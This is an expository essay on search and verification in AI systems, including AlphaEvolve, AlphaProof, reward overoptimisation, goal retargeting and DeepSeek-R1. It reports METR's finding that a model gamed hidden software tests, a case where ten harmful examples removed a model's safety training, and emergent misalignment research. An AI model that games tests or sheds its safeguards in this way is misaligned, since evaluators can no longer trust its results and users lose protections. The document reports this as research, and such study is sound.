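Three systems show the range of designs. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes LLM-Modulo, in which a language model writes plans and other programs check them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains how AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, proves theorems.

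| System | Generator | Verifier | Search rule | What to replace for a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo | a language model that writes whole plans | a set of critics, each checking one requirement | send the objections back and ask for another plan | the stated goal or the critics |
| AlphaEvolve | two Gemini models that edit code | a scoring function written by the user | build on programs that scored well, while keeping a varied collection | the scoring function, usually with new instructions and a new starting program |
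| AlphaProof | a network that suggests proof steps | Lean, a program that checks formal proofs | tree search guided by a learned value function | the theorem to prove |

### Checking plans

In LLM-Modulo's tests on planning problems, the main critic was VAL, a program that checks a plan step by step against a formal model of what each action requires and changes. A critic may report only that a plan has failed, name one error, or list all the errors. The system adds this feedback to the next prompt.

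GPT-4 alone solved about 34% of 600 Blocksworld problems. With VAL checking its plans, the success rate reached 82% within 15 rounds of feedback. In Mystery Blocksworld, which disguises the names, GPT-4 alone solved 4.3% at best, and GPT-4 with VAL reached only about 10%. Kambhampati and colleagues say the model had trouble producing plausible plans to check. Any plan the combined system returned was correct according to VAL's model. In their terms, the critics make the system *sound*, meaning that it returns no wrong plans. Its *completeness* depends on the generator, where completeness means finding a plan whenever one exists.

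Asking the model to check its own work did not replace an external checker. In graph colouring, where neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 did worse when it criticised its own answers, because it failed to recognise correct ones and moved on to wrong ones.

The claim that language models can't plan is out of date. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the much larger problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it. But a sound checker can guarantee that a plan works, which even a better generator can't do.

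Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can handle, but critics are easy to combine. For a travel-planning benchmark, the team wrote critics for the traveller's budget and for common-sense requirements such as a variety of attractions. A developer could add a limit on walking distance by writing another critic. Within ten rounds, the loop produced about six times as many passing plans as the baselines. The best earlier methods had a pass rate of only 0.7% with GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the improved rate was still only about 4%.

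### Evolving programs

An AlphaEvolve user writes a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. If the user wants large networks of points without triangles, for example, the function could check the program's network for triangles and return its number of links. To forbid squares instead, the user would change the check.

In each round, the system draws a parent program and a few others from its database and gives them to a language model along with their scores. The model proposes an edit, and the system runs the edited program and adds the result to the database. The evolved program is often itself a search procedure, so a single call to the language model can start a search through millions of candidates, which takes far less compute than calling the model for each one.

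Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best comparable method, from 1969, needed 49. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and beat it about 20%. It also found a job-scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

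To find out how much the feedback contributed, the team ran a version that gave the language models the same initial program every time. This version had the same verifier but did clearly worse than the full system on both problems tested. A version with only one small language model also did worse on the one problem where they tested it.

Changing the goal can be quick. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), and setting up each problem took them up to a few hours on average. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to code for computing on encrypted data, using new instructions, a code example and an evaluator.

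But a scoring function can take a long time to get right. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and rewards that guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. The mathematical problems were probably easier to set up because most already had a clear numerical score, and one member of the team had helped develop AlphaEvolve.

### Proving theorems

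Lean displays what a proof has established so far and what remains to be proved. A user advances the proof with commands called *tactics*. AlphaProof's network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs, and Lean carries out each tactic or rejects it.

Every tactic earns a reward of −1. If a proof splits into two parts that need three and five steps, its value is −5, the value of the longer part. This rewards the network for dividing problems evenly.

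The network takes the theorem still to be proved as part of its input, so its value function resembles the universal value functions V(s, g) of goal-conditioned agents. A new theorem therefore doesn't leave the search with values for an old goal, which is what happened when the reward moved in the corridor. This flexibility required training on about 80 million formal problems, which took around 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's specialised AI processor).

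The table shows how the share of problems solved rose with the computation spent on each problem. The Putnam competition is for undergraduates.

| Average computation per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes of search | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours of search | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days of extra training | 53.9% | 45.5% |
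| 500 TPU days of extra training | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long added 10 to 12 percentage points. For the last two rows, AlphaProof generated variants of the target problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained its network on them before trying again. This produces new weights for that one problem, so a new theorem can require additional training as well as a new input.

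At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof worked on five problems, and another system handled the geometry problem. Four of the five required finding an answer as well as proving it. Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. It then solved three of the five, each after two or three days of extra training, but neither of the combinatorics problems.

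### What the generator never proposes

A verifier can only select from the candidates it receives. Suppose that each attempt has an independent probability p of being correct. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one correct answer, and the number of attempts needed for a 90% chance, are

$$1-(1-p)^k \qquad\text{and}\qquad k=\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{2.3}{p}$$

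The generator needs 230 attempts if p is 0.01 and about 230,000 if p is 0.00001. If p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

A new verifier can only choose among the candidates the model has produced. Suppose a language model has written 230 sorting programs and the verifier has picked the fastest. If the developer now wants the shortest, a new verifier can rank the same programs immediately. But if the developer wants a method that the model proposes only once in 100,000 attempts, there is about a 0.2% chance that any of the 230 programs uses it.

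The average success rate can also make repetition look more useful than it is. If GPT-4 had a 34% chance of solving each Blocksworld problem, 15 independent attempts would have solved 99.8% of them, but the loop solved only 82%. In the disguised version, a uniform 4.3% chance would have solved 48%, but the loop solved about 10%. The tests may have differed in other ways, but the likely reason is that the chance of success varies between problems. The model solves some easily and has almost no chance on others, so further attempts at those achieve little.

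AlphaProof's results suggest a similar limit. After extra training, it solved 75.7% of the past Olympiad problems in number theory and 72.6% in algebra, but only 20.3% in combinatorics. Lean checks proofs in all three subjects, so the verifier is unlikely to be the cause of the gap. The combinatorics problems may simply be harder, or more awkward to state formally. Training also changed what search could achieve, as the final network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search simulations, a level earlier versions never reached even with far more search.

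Feedback can make a rare answer reachable by dividing the work into steps. Suppose a solution requires three changes to a program, and the generator has a 1% chance of making the right next change on each attempt. If the changes are independent, the generator needs a million attempts on average to make all three at once. If the score improves after each correct change and the system keeps the improved program, it needs only 300 on average. This would explain why AlphaEvolve did worse when it always returned to the initial program.

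The saving depends on a score that rewards partial progress. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve sometimes struggled on problems without a smooth score. The choice of language model also mattered. On a simple problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

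### Passing the check without doing the job

Even an exact verifier checks only what somebody has written down. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem, so experts translated AlphaProof's five Olympiad problems by hand. The developers also had to reject tactics that used a Lean placeholder for unfinished parts of a proof. In the matrix problem, AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounded numbers to the nearest whole or half before checking them, so that an approximate answer couldn't pass as an exact one.

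Errors in the verifier matter more when correct answers are rare. If it accepts every correct answer and wrongly accepts a fraction q of the others, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and q the chance that the checker accepts a wrong answer. If both are 0.01, about half of the accepted answers are correct. If p falls to 0.00001 and q stays the same, only about one in a thousand is correct. More attempts then produce more accepted answers, but nearly all of them are wrong.

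Some objectives have no exact test. AlphaEvolve can use a separate language model to rate how simple a program is, and developers often train reward models to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Selecting the highest-scoring answer favours answers that the reward model overrates, much as planners favour plans that a world model overrates. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, a candidate that scores 4 points above average has a true quality only 2 points above average, on average.

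In that simple case, stronger selection still improves true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that, in practice, stronger selection eventually makes quality worse. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. They then had a language model generate n answers, selected the one a smaller model rated highest, and measured that answer's quality with the gold model.

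They expressed the strength of selection as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected answers and the language model's ordinary ones. For the best of n answers, this gives

$$d=\sqrt{\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}}, \qquad R=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where R is the gain in true quality, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the smaller model's own score keeps rising. For example, if the peak came at 1,000 answers, choosing the best of 10 would give 74% of the maximum gain and the best of 100 would give 95%. The best of 60,000 would give only 91%. Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000.

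When they used the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning, a different formula fitted better:

$$R=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that this formula also describes methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. So the problem occurs with more than one way of optimising.

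A larger study has since measured how much additional preference data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion weights and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained these on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The highest true gain grew roughly as

$$a+b\sqrt{\ln M}$$

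where M is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted constants. If a were zero, 500 times as much data would raise the maximum gain by only about 40%. Growth in proportion to ln M fitted the smallest reward model's results almost equally well, but either formula implies strongly diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues recommend allowing stronger selection only as the amount of preference data grows. Their study measured the height of the peak, not the decline after it, and like Gao and colleagues they used a model in place of human judges.

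Retargeting a system that uses a learned verifier therefore takes more work than editing a scoring function, because the verifier needs new comparisons for the new objective. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

An agent that can run code can also satisfy a verifier by interfering with the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one case, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating, and it detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had evaluated with the same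 agent software.

METR summarises a model's performance as a 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs to complete the task. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
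| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although both come from the same attempts. METR considers none of the three a robust measure of the model's capabilities. The highest estimate is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR warns that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

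## Can a finished network be given a new goal by retraining or editing it?

A new verifier changes which of a generator's answers are kept, but the generator's weights still determine which answers it is likely to propose. To change what it proposes, a developer has to retrain or edit the network. Retraining adjusts the weights using new examples or rewards. Editing means finding the numbers inside the network that matter for its goal and overwriting them.

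### What retraining costs

The most familiar case of retraining for a new objective is instruction tuning, which turns a text predictor into a model that does what the user asks. In 2022, OpenAI published how much compute it used for an early example, InstructGPT, which started from GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. One petaflop/s-day in the table is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.

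| Stage | Data | Compute (petaflop/s-days) | Relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | about 300 billion tokens | 3,640 | 100% |
| Tuning on written demonstrations | about 13,000 prompts | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning from human preferences | about 31,000 prompts, plus 33,000 for the reward model | 60 | 1.6% |

People preferred answers from a tuned model with only 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3. The tuned models kept most of GPT-3's competence after the change of objective, though they did worse on some standard language tests until OpenAI mixed ordinary text back into the training. Developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning, so the last row shows less than they use today.

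Tuning takes little data and computation because pretraining has already taught the model most of the skills involved. For the same reason, a little more tuning can undo it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. The model then complied with many requests that its safety training had taught it to refuse, so its earlier behaviour had evidently remained easy to restore.

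### Retraining an agent to hunt cows

A game-playing agent with a fixed reward allows a more controlled test. In *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (2025), Thomas Bush trained a transformer with about 5 million weights to play the survival game Craftax for a billion steps. The game rewards an agent the first time it completes each of many achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Bush then trained versions of the agent for another 50 million steps, 5% of the original amount, each with a different reward. One version earned rewards only for killing cows, another only for making torches, and others for mining iron or placing stone on lava. A penalty on changes to the weights kept the new agents' weights close to those of the original.

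Bush next copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the fully retrained one on the new reward. When he repeated the retraining with five different sets of game worlds, many of the same weights were among those that changed most, whereas random choice would have produced almost no overlap. The weights for hunting zombies also overlapped with those for hunting skeletons, which takes similar skills. When he copied in the weights for two goals together, the agent mostly pursued both.

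However, these goals were easy to switch to because the agent had already practised all of them in the original game. Most had earned a reward the first time the agent achieved them, and placing stone on water or lava had helped it get around. Bush measured only how well the agent did on the new rewards, so the experiment doesn't show how much of its general play it kept, or whether the old behaviour would return with further training.

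Retraining on a new objective can also overwrite the old one. For example, Alam's vision-language models got worse at playing a game by one rule after training on the opposite rule.

### Is a goal stored in one place?

If changing 500 weights can redirect an agent, the change may work by altering how readily the agent uses skills it already has, so it doesn't show that the goal is stored in those weights. Bush himself thought that training an agent to gather coal might just strengthen whatever rules of thumb it already had for gathering coal.

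In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of programming help in which the code contained security flaws that the model did not mention. The tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers about subjects unrelated to programming, such as recommending dangerous actions or claiming that AI should rule over humans. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions chosen to bring them out. This wider effect, which Betley and colleagues called *emergent misalignment*, disappeared when the training examples contained the same flawed code but the user had asked for it for a security class.

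One possible explanation is that a language model averages over possible aims, and tuning can make one aim more probable everywhere. Suppose harmful aims start with odds of 1 to 999, and the flawed code multiplies those odds by 250. Harmful aims would then account for about 20% of answers, even on cooking or history. Raising the probability of one aim may take a smaller change to the network than teaching it a habit that applies only to code. The effect disappears when the requests in the examples say the code is for a class, because the examples no longer suggest a harmful aim.

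Researchers at OpenAI later found support for this kind of explanation. They identified a pattern in GPT-4o's internal activity associated with morally questionable characters in text. Strengthening or weakening this pattern strongly affected the misaligned behaviour. Fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored its normal behaviour.

But the effect varies between questions, which we wouldn't expect if a single switch controlled good and bad conduct. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This worked even with activity from the model that had only been pretrained. If the model does average over aims, the questions may differ in how probable a harmful aim was before the tuning.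 Narrow tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in similar directions for the training prompts and the unrelated evaluation questions, so the model seems to use some of the same machinery for both. The researchers tried various training schedules but found no strong example of a model that had learned the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere.

A model's behavior on many subjects thus seems to depend partly on something shared and fairly compact. But the experiments found something more like a character or an attitude than a place where a developer could write in any goal. They also show that a developer can redirect a model with little effort but may not control how far the change spreads.

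### Pointing a search at a new target

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed changing a network's goal directly. Wentworth argued that researchers with very good tools for *interpretability*, the study of what a network computes internally, could "just retarget the search". They would find the network's internal concept for whatever they want it to pursue, find the search process it uses to make plans, and rewire that process to target that concept.

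The proposal needs two assumptions. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that different minds tend to form the same concepts because those concepts reflect the structure of the world. If this is true, a capable AI system may already have a concept of human values, or of what its user intends. The second is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network. AI safety researchers use the term *mesa-optimiser* for a trained network that runs its own search to pursue its own objective.

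In a follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth described such a search as one that takes a problem as input and can handle a wide range of problems, much as a route-finding program accepts any start and destination. It can also call itself on smaller problems. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, for example, it might first look for a route to Sacramento. To give the network a new goal, a researcher would change only the outermost problem and leave the search free to set its own smaller ones.

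Redirecting the search would remove the *inner alignment* problem, in which a network learns a goal other than the one its developers trained it for. It would not solve *outer alignment*, the problem of choosing a good goal. Wentworth admitted that his scheme was not robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expected that researchers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a system with the wrong goal became capable. He guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express in a network's own concepts than "human values".

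He still held to the plan three years later. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he described understanding natural abstraction as the main bottleneck. His standard example is a gas in a box, where collisions quickly wipe out any useful information about individual molecules, so any observer trying to predict the gas ends up relying on its energy, volume and number of particles. He wrote that much less is known about how a neural network represents such concepts. A commenter doubted that the argument would extend to the concepts that matter most here, since "love" and "humour" may depend on how human minds are built. An AI system might predict people quite well with concepts that only partly match their own.

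### Would a network contain such a search?

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised two main objections in the comments on Wentworth's post. He thought that the systems people should worry about probably wouldn't contain a retargetable search. He also pointed out that other safety methods still work to some extent with poor interpretability tools. In *debate*, for example, two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and one could support an accusation with even crude evidence about the other's internal activity. Redirecting a search requires finding both the search and the right concept, so partial understanding may be useless. Wentworth agreed that their disagreement depended on these two points.

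Shah doubted that the search would exist mainly because it would take too much computation. A network that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but then most of the work is generating those plans, and changing the goal used in the final comparison may achieve little. Similarly, a verifier can't select the right answer if the generator never proposes it.

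Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. He gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding method, which always examines next the position n with the lowest value of

$$f(n)=g(n)+h(n)$$

Here g(n) is the distance travelled so far and h(n) is a *heuristic*, an estimate of the distance remaining. Shah answered that changing the goal would also require a new heuristic, and that it was unclear how to get one. Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics by *relaxation*, dropping some of the constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. For example, a maze without its walls is open space, so the straight-line distance between any two points is a usable estimate.

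A large open grid, where an agent can move up, down, left or right, shows how much the heuristic matters. Suppose the goal moves from ten squares right of the start to ten squares left of it. A* examines the following number of positions before reaching the new goal.

| Heuristic | Positions examined |
|---|---|
| Distance to the new goal, ignoring obstacles | 10 |
| None (h = 0 everywhere) | 181 |
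| Distance to the old goal | 371 |

The old heuristic is worse than none, because it makes the search explore the right-hand side first. Even a network that really searches would therefore be hard to redirect if it had stored heuristics for a single goal, though it would be easy to redirect if it worked out new ones for each goal.

Shah expected a trained network to rely mostly on stored shortcuts. He argued that if a network always searches for the same thing, training should fill it with shortcuts that work only for that thing. Wentworth was imagining a network that uses its search on many different problems, so the heuristics have to be general. Shah asked why, if a researcher could harmlessly replace the part that chooses those problems with a fixed goal, training hadn't already replaced it with a fixed concept of reward. Wentworth answered that the search needs to set itself new subproblems,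 and that he would fix only the outermost problem. Shah accepted that a trained network could be built this way, but still expected search to play a minor role.

They also disagreed about whether someone with full access to an adult's brain could easily redirect that person's goals. Shah doubted it, while Wentworth thought it could basically be done, though the result would be very unlike a normal person. As evidence, Wentworth listed jobs a colleague had taken on, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. He conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored answers. Taking on a job is closer to following an instruction than to having a goal replaced, so the example shows that people can plan for new ends, but not that their deepest aims are stored in one place where they could be edited.

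The thought experiment about retargeting Stockfish comes from another researcher, Mark Xu, who used it in the same comments to argue that a retargeted system might not be able to compete. He compared the likely gap to the one between an older machine-learning method and modern neural networks. Another commenter replied that with good enough interpretability tools, people could redirect all the relevant systems, which would then pursue human values inefficiently but well enough. This reply assumes that nobody would run a powerful system that hadn't been redirected.

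Some trained networks seem to search. Bush cites work, including his own, on an agent that had learned to plan by searching both forwards and backwards, although nobody had programmed it to. But the environment was Sokoban, where the goal is always to get crates onto their targets, so the researchers couldn't test whether the search could be given a different goal.

Reasoning models now use large amounts of compute to explore possible answers, which weakens the argument that search takes too much compute. When commenters raised this, Shah stood by his view, saying that thinking for longer can improve a system's answers without the system having an explicit internal goal that somebody could edit. A user can redirect these models with a new prompt or verifier, but only as long as the models follow instructions, and Wentworth's scheme was meant for cases where they might not.

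### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

Researchers have tried this type of editing on small agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network with 3.5 million weights that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese about 71% of the time.

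The choice was partly predictable. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when the route was short, and also when the cheese was close in a straight line, even if a wall lay between them. A planner trying to reach the cheese quickly would consider only the length of the route. Mini and colleagues concluded that the network pursued several goals, depending on the situation, and that nearby cheese helped to trigger one of them.

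About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids of 16 by 16 numbers. The team inspected these grids and found 11 in which high values marked the position of the cheese. To check this, they replaced those 11 grids with the ones the network had produced for a different maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of decision in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 11 grids therefore carry mainly the cheese's position, but apparently some other information as well.

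The team then removed the cheese and set a single number in one grid to a high value. The network often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They scored each target square by the average probability the network gave to the moves leading straight to it, using the geometric mean:

$$P=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

where t is the number of moves. Across all squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are not success rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path without a wrong turn only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. It might still get there after a detour.

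Editing worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, so the network's old tendency to go there still had some influence. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

Mini and colleagues also subtracted the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese. The network then largely ignored the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined it behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the same difference did not make it seek cheese more strongly. A similar edit for the top-right corner drew the network there when added but did not repel it when subtracted.

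These results show that editing a network can redirect it without new data or training. But the edits seem mostly to have changed the cheese location represented inside the network, which still went to cheese or to the corner. This is much like giving a goal-conditioned policy a new location, and it would not let anyone make the network avoid cheese or visit two places in order. The edits also did not require the network to contain a search.

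### Looking for a goal in the Craftax agent

Finding a goal is harder when no object on the screen stands for it. *Looking for Goal Representations in an RL Agent* (2024) describes the task as finding what sets the target of an agent's search, and treats choosing a good goal as a separate problem. Bush tried to find the goal in his Craftax agent before he turned to its weights. He hoped that Craftax's long chains of prerequisites had encouraged the agent to plan. For example, the agent needs wood to make a crafting table and a crafting table to make a pickaxe.

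Bush trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's observations did just as well. An agent that has no wood and is standing beside a tree will probably gather wood, and predicting this doesn't require access to its plans. When Bush used the probes' directions to push the agent's activity towards a different goal, its behaviour did not change to match that goal.

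Bush therefore concluded that the agent had partly retargetable reflexes tied to particular goals, but no retargetable long-range reasoning. *Searching for Goals*, another version of his report, reaches the same conclusion. But the evidence about reasoning consists mostly of negative results. A linear probe can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form, and he tested only the goals he had thought of.

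The successful edits to the weights didn't avoid retraining either, because Bush had to retrain the agent for each goal to find out which 500 or 50,000 weights to copy. He found no common set of weights that he could change to give the agent a goal of his choice. He suggested that agents built on language models might be easier to redirect, because their training text may already have taught them about almost any goal a developer would want.

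## Does frontier training favour search or learned policies?

The strongest language models combine search and learned policies. They write out long reasoning before they answer, which works somewhat like a search, but training shapes how they reason. Developers have to decide how much computation to use in training and how much to use when the model answers a question.

### Learning from checked answers

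The main training method is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, in which a verifier scores the model's own attempts at a problem. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives an unusually detailed account of it. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by this method alone and added further training stages to produce R1.

For each question, R1-Zero writes 16 solutions. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the submitted code on tests, and gives a reward r of 1 or 0. (A separate reward for using the required format doesn't affect the principle.) The program then works out how much better or worse each solution did than the rest of its group:

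$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

If two of the 16 solutions are correct, each of them gets a score of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If 14 are correct, each correct solution gets only +0.38. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. Training then changes the weights to increase the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

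where ρ is the new probability of the solution divided by its old one. Solutions with positive scores become more probable and the others less so. The clipping removes the incentive to push a probability far in a single update, and the last term penalises drifting away from an earlier version of the model.

Sampling solutions and scoring them is a simple search, so this resembles the AlphaZero loop, in which the network learns to produce directly the moves that its search found. But AlphaZero's search compares individual moves, whereas the verifier here judges only complete solutions. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) points out that every step in a solution therefore gets the same credit, including mistakes that the model later corrected. It also notes that if no solution in the group is correct, all the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If each solution had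 a 0.1% chance of being correct, about 98% of groups of 16 would contain no correct solution.

### Fewer attempts, longer answers

Training R1-Zero moved into its weights work that would otherwise have taken repeated attempts at run time. On the 2024 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, its accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. If the untrained model had had the same 15.6% chance on every problem, it would have needed nine attempts at each and a perfect checker to reach 77.9%. Real problems vary in difficulty, so it would probably have needed many more.

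Training can also use verifiers that can't be used on new questions after the model is released. A program that compares answers with a list of known solutions can score millions of attempts in training, but it can't score an answer to a question that isn't on the list. New questions need checks that work without a known answer, such as software tests or a proof checker.

Training also shifted some computation to run time. R1-Zero's solutions grew steadily longer as it learned to check its work and try alternatives, although DeepSeek rewarded only the results. About 8,200 steps into training, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and solution length jumped.

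The finished R1 also reasons for longer on harder problems. On a set of 2024 competition problems, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. It solved 61.8% of the set with an average of 8,793 tokens, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, solved 24.7% with 711. Extra attempts didn't make up for the lack of long reasoning. On AIME 2024, taking GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts raised its accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Each attempt starts from scratch, so the model can't correct earlier errors as it could within one long piece of reasoning.

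### Copying the reasoning into smaller models

A developer can give these habits to a smaller model by distillation. DeepSeek generated about 800,000 training examples with R1 and trained existing open models to reproduce them, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in one attempt.

| Model | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|
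| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 72.6 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights, own reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion weights, distilled from R1 | 28.9 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 32.9 |

A model with 32 billion weights did much better when trained to copy reasoning than when it developed its own over more than 10,000 training steps. The smallest model trained to copy reasoning beat GPT-4o at mathematics but not at programming.

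In this kind of distillation, a student of R1 learns to write out attempts and corrections as well as answers, and it still has to do that work for each question. DeepMind's chess transformer, by contrast, learned Stockfish's evaluations and then played without searching. The student model's procedure resembles the internal planning described by Schultz and colleagues, except that R1's reasoning has no fixed tree format.

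Some distillation happens by accident. DeepSeek found that the web pages used to pretrain its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may not have discovered its reasoning habits entirely by itself. To check this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-weight Qwen model released before the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Reinforcement learning could evidently produce a good deal of reasoning skill without a reasoning model to imitate.

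### Why DeepSeek dropped tree search

Before settling on this method, DeepSeek tried one closer to AlphaZero's. It had the model divide its answers into marked steps, ran Monte Carlo tree search over the steps with a learned value function, and trained both the model and the value function on what the search found.

The first obstacle was the number of possible sequences. Ten moves of chess allow roughly 10¹⁵, at 35 legal moves per turn, while ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 10⁵⁰. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each position, but the search then tended to get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. DeepSeek also struggled to train a value function that could judge unfinished reasoning, and without one the model couldn't keep improving as AlphaZero had.

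DeepSeek had similar trouble with *process reward models*, which score each step of the reasoning instead of the final answer. Individual steps are hard to define, and it is even harder to tell whether one is correct. The model being trained can also learn to exploit the reward model's errors. DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but not useful enough in large-scale training to justify the extra computation.

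DeepSeek warns that these failures don't prove the methods can't work, and says that tree search can help at run time if a good value function already exists. The choice of search matters too. Aichmüller and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo tree search is poorly suited to puzzles with a single distant goal. They instead trained their planning networks with a weighted form of A*, and counted a problem as fully learned when the search examined only positions on its solution path, which meant the network could solve that problem without search. But their program had an exact model of what each action would do and a reliable test for reaching the goal, and written reasoning offers neither.

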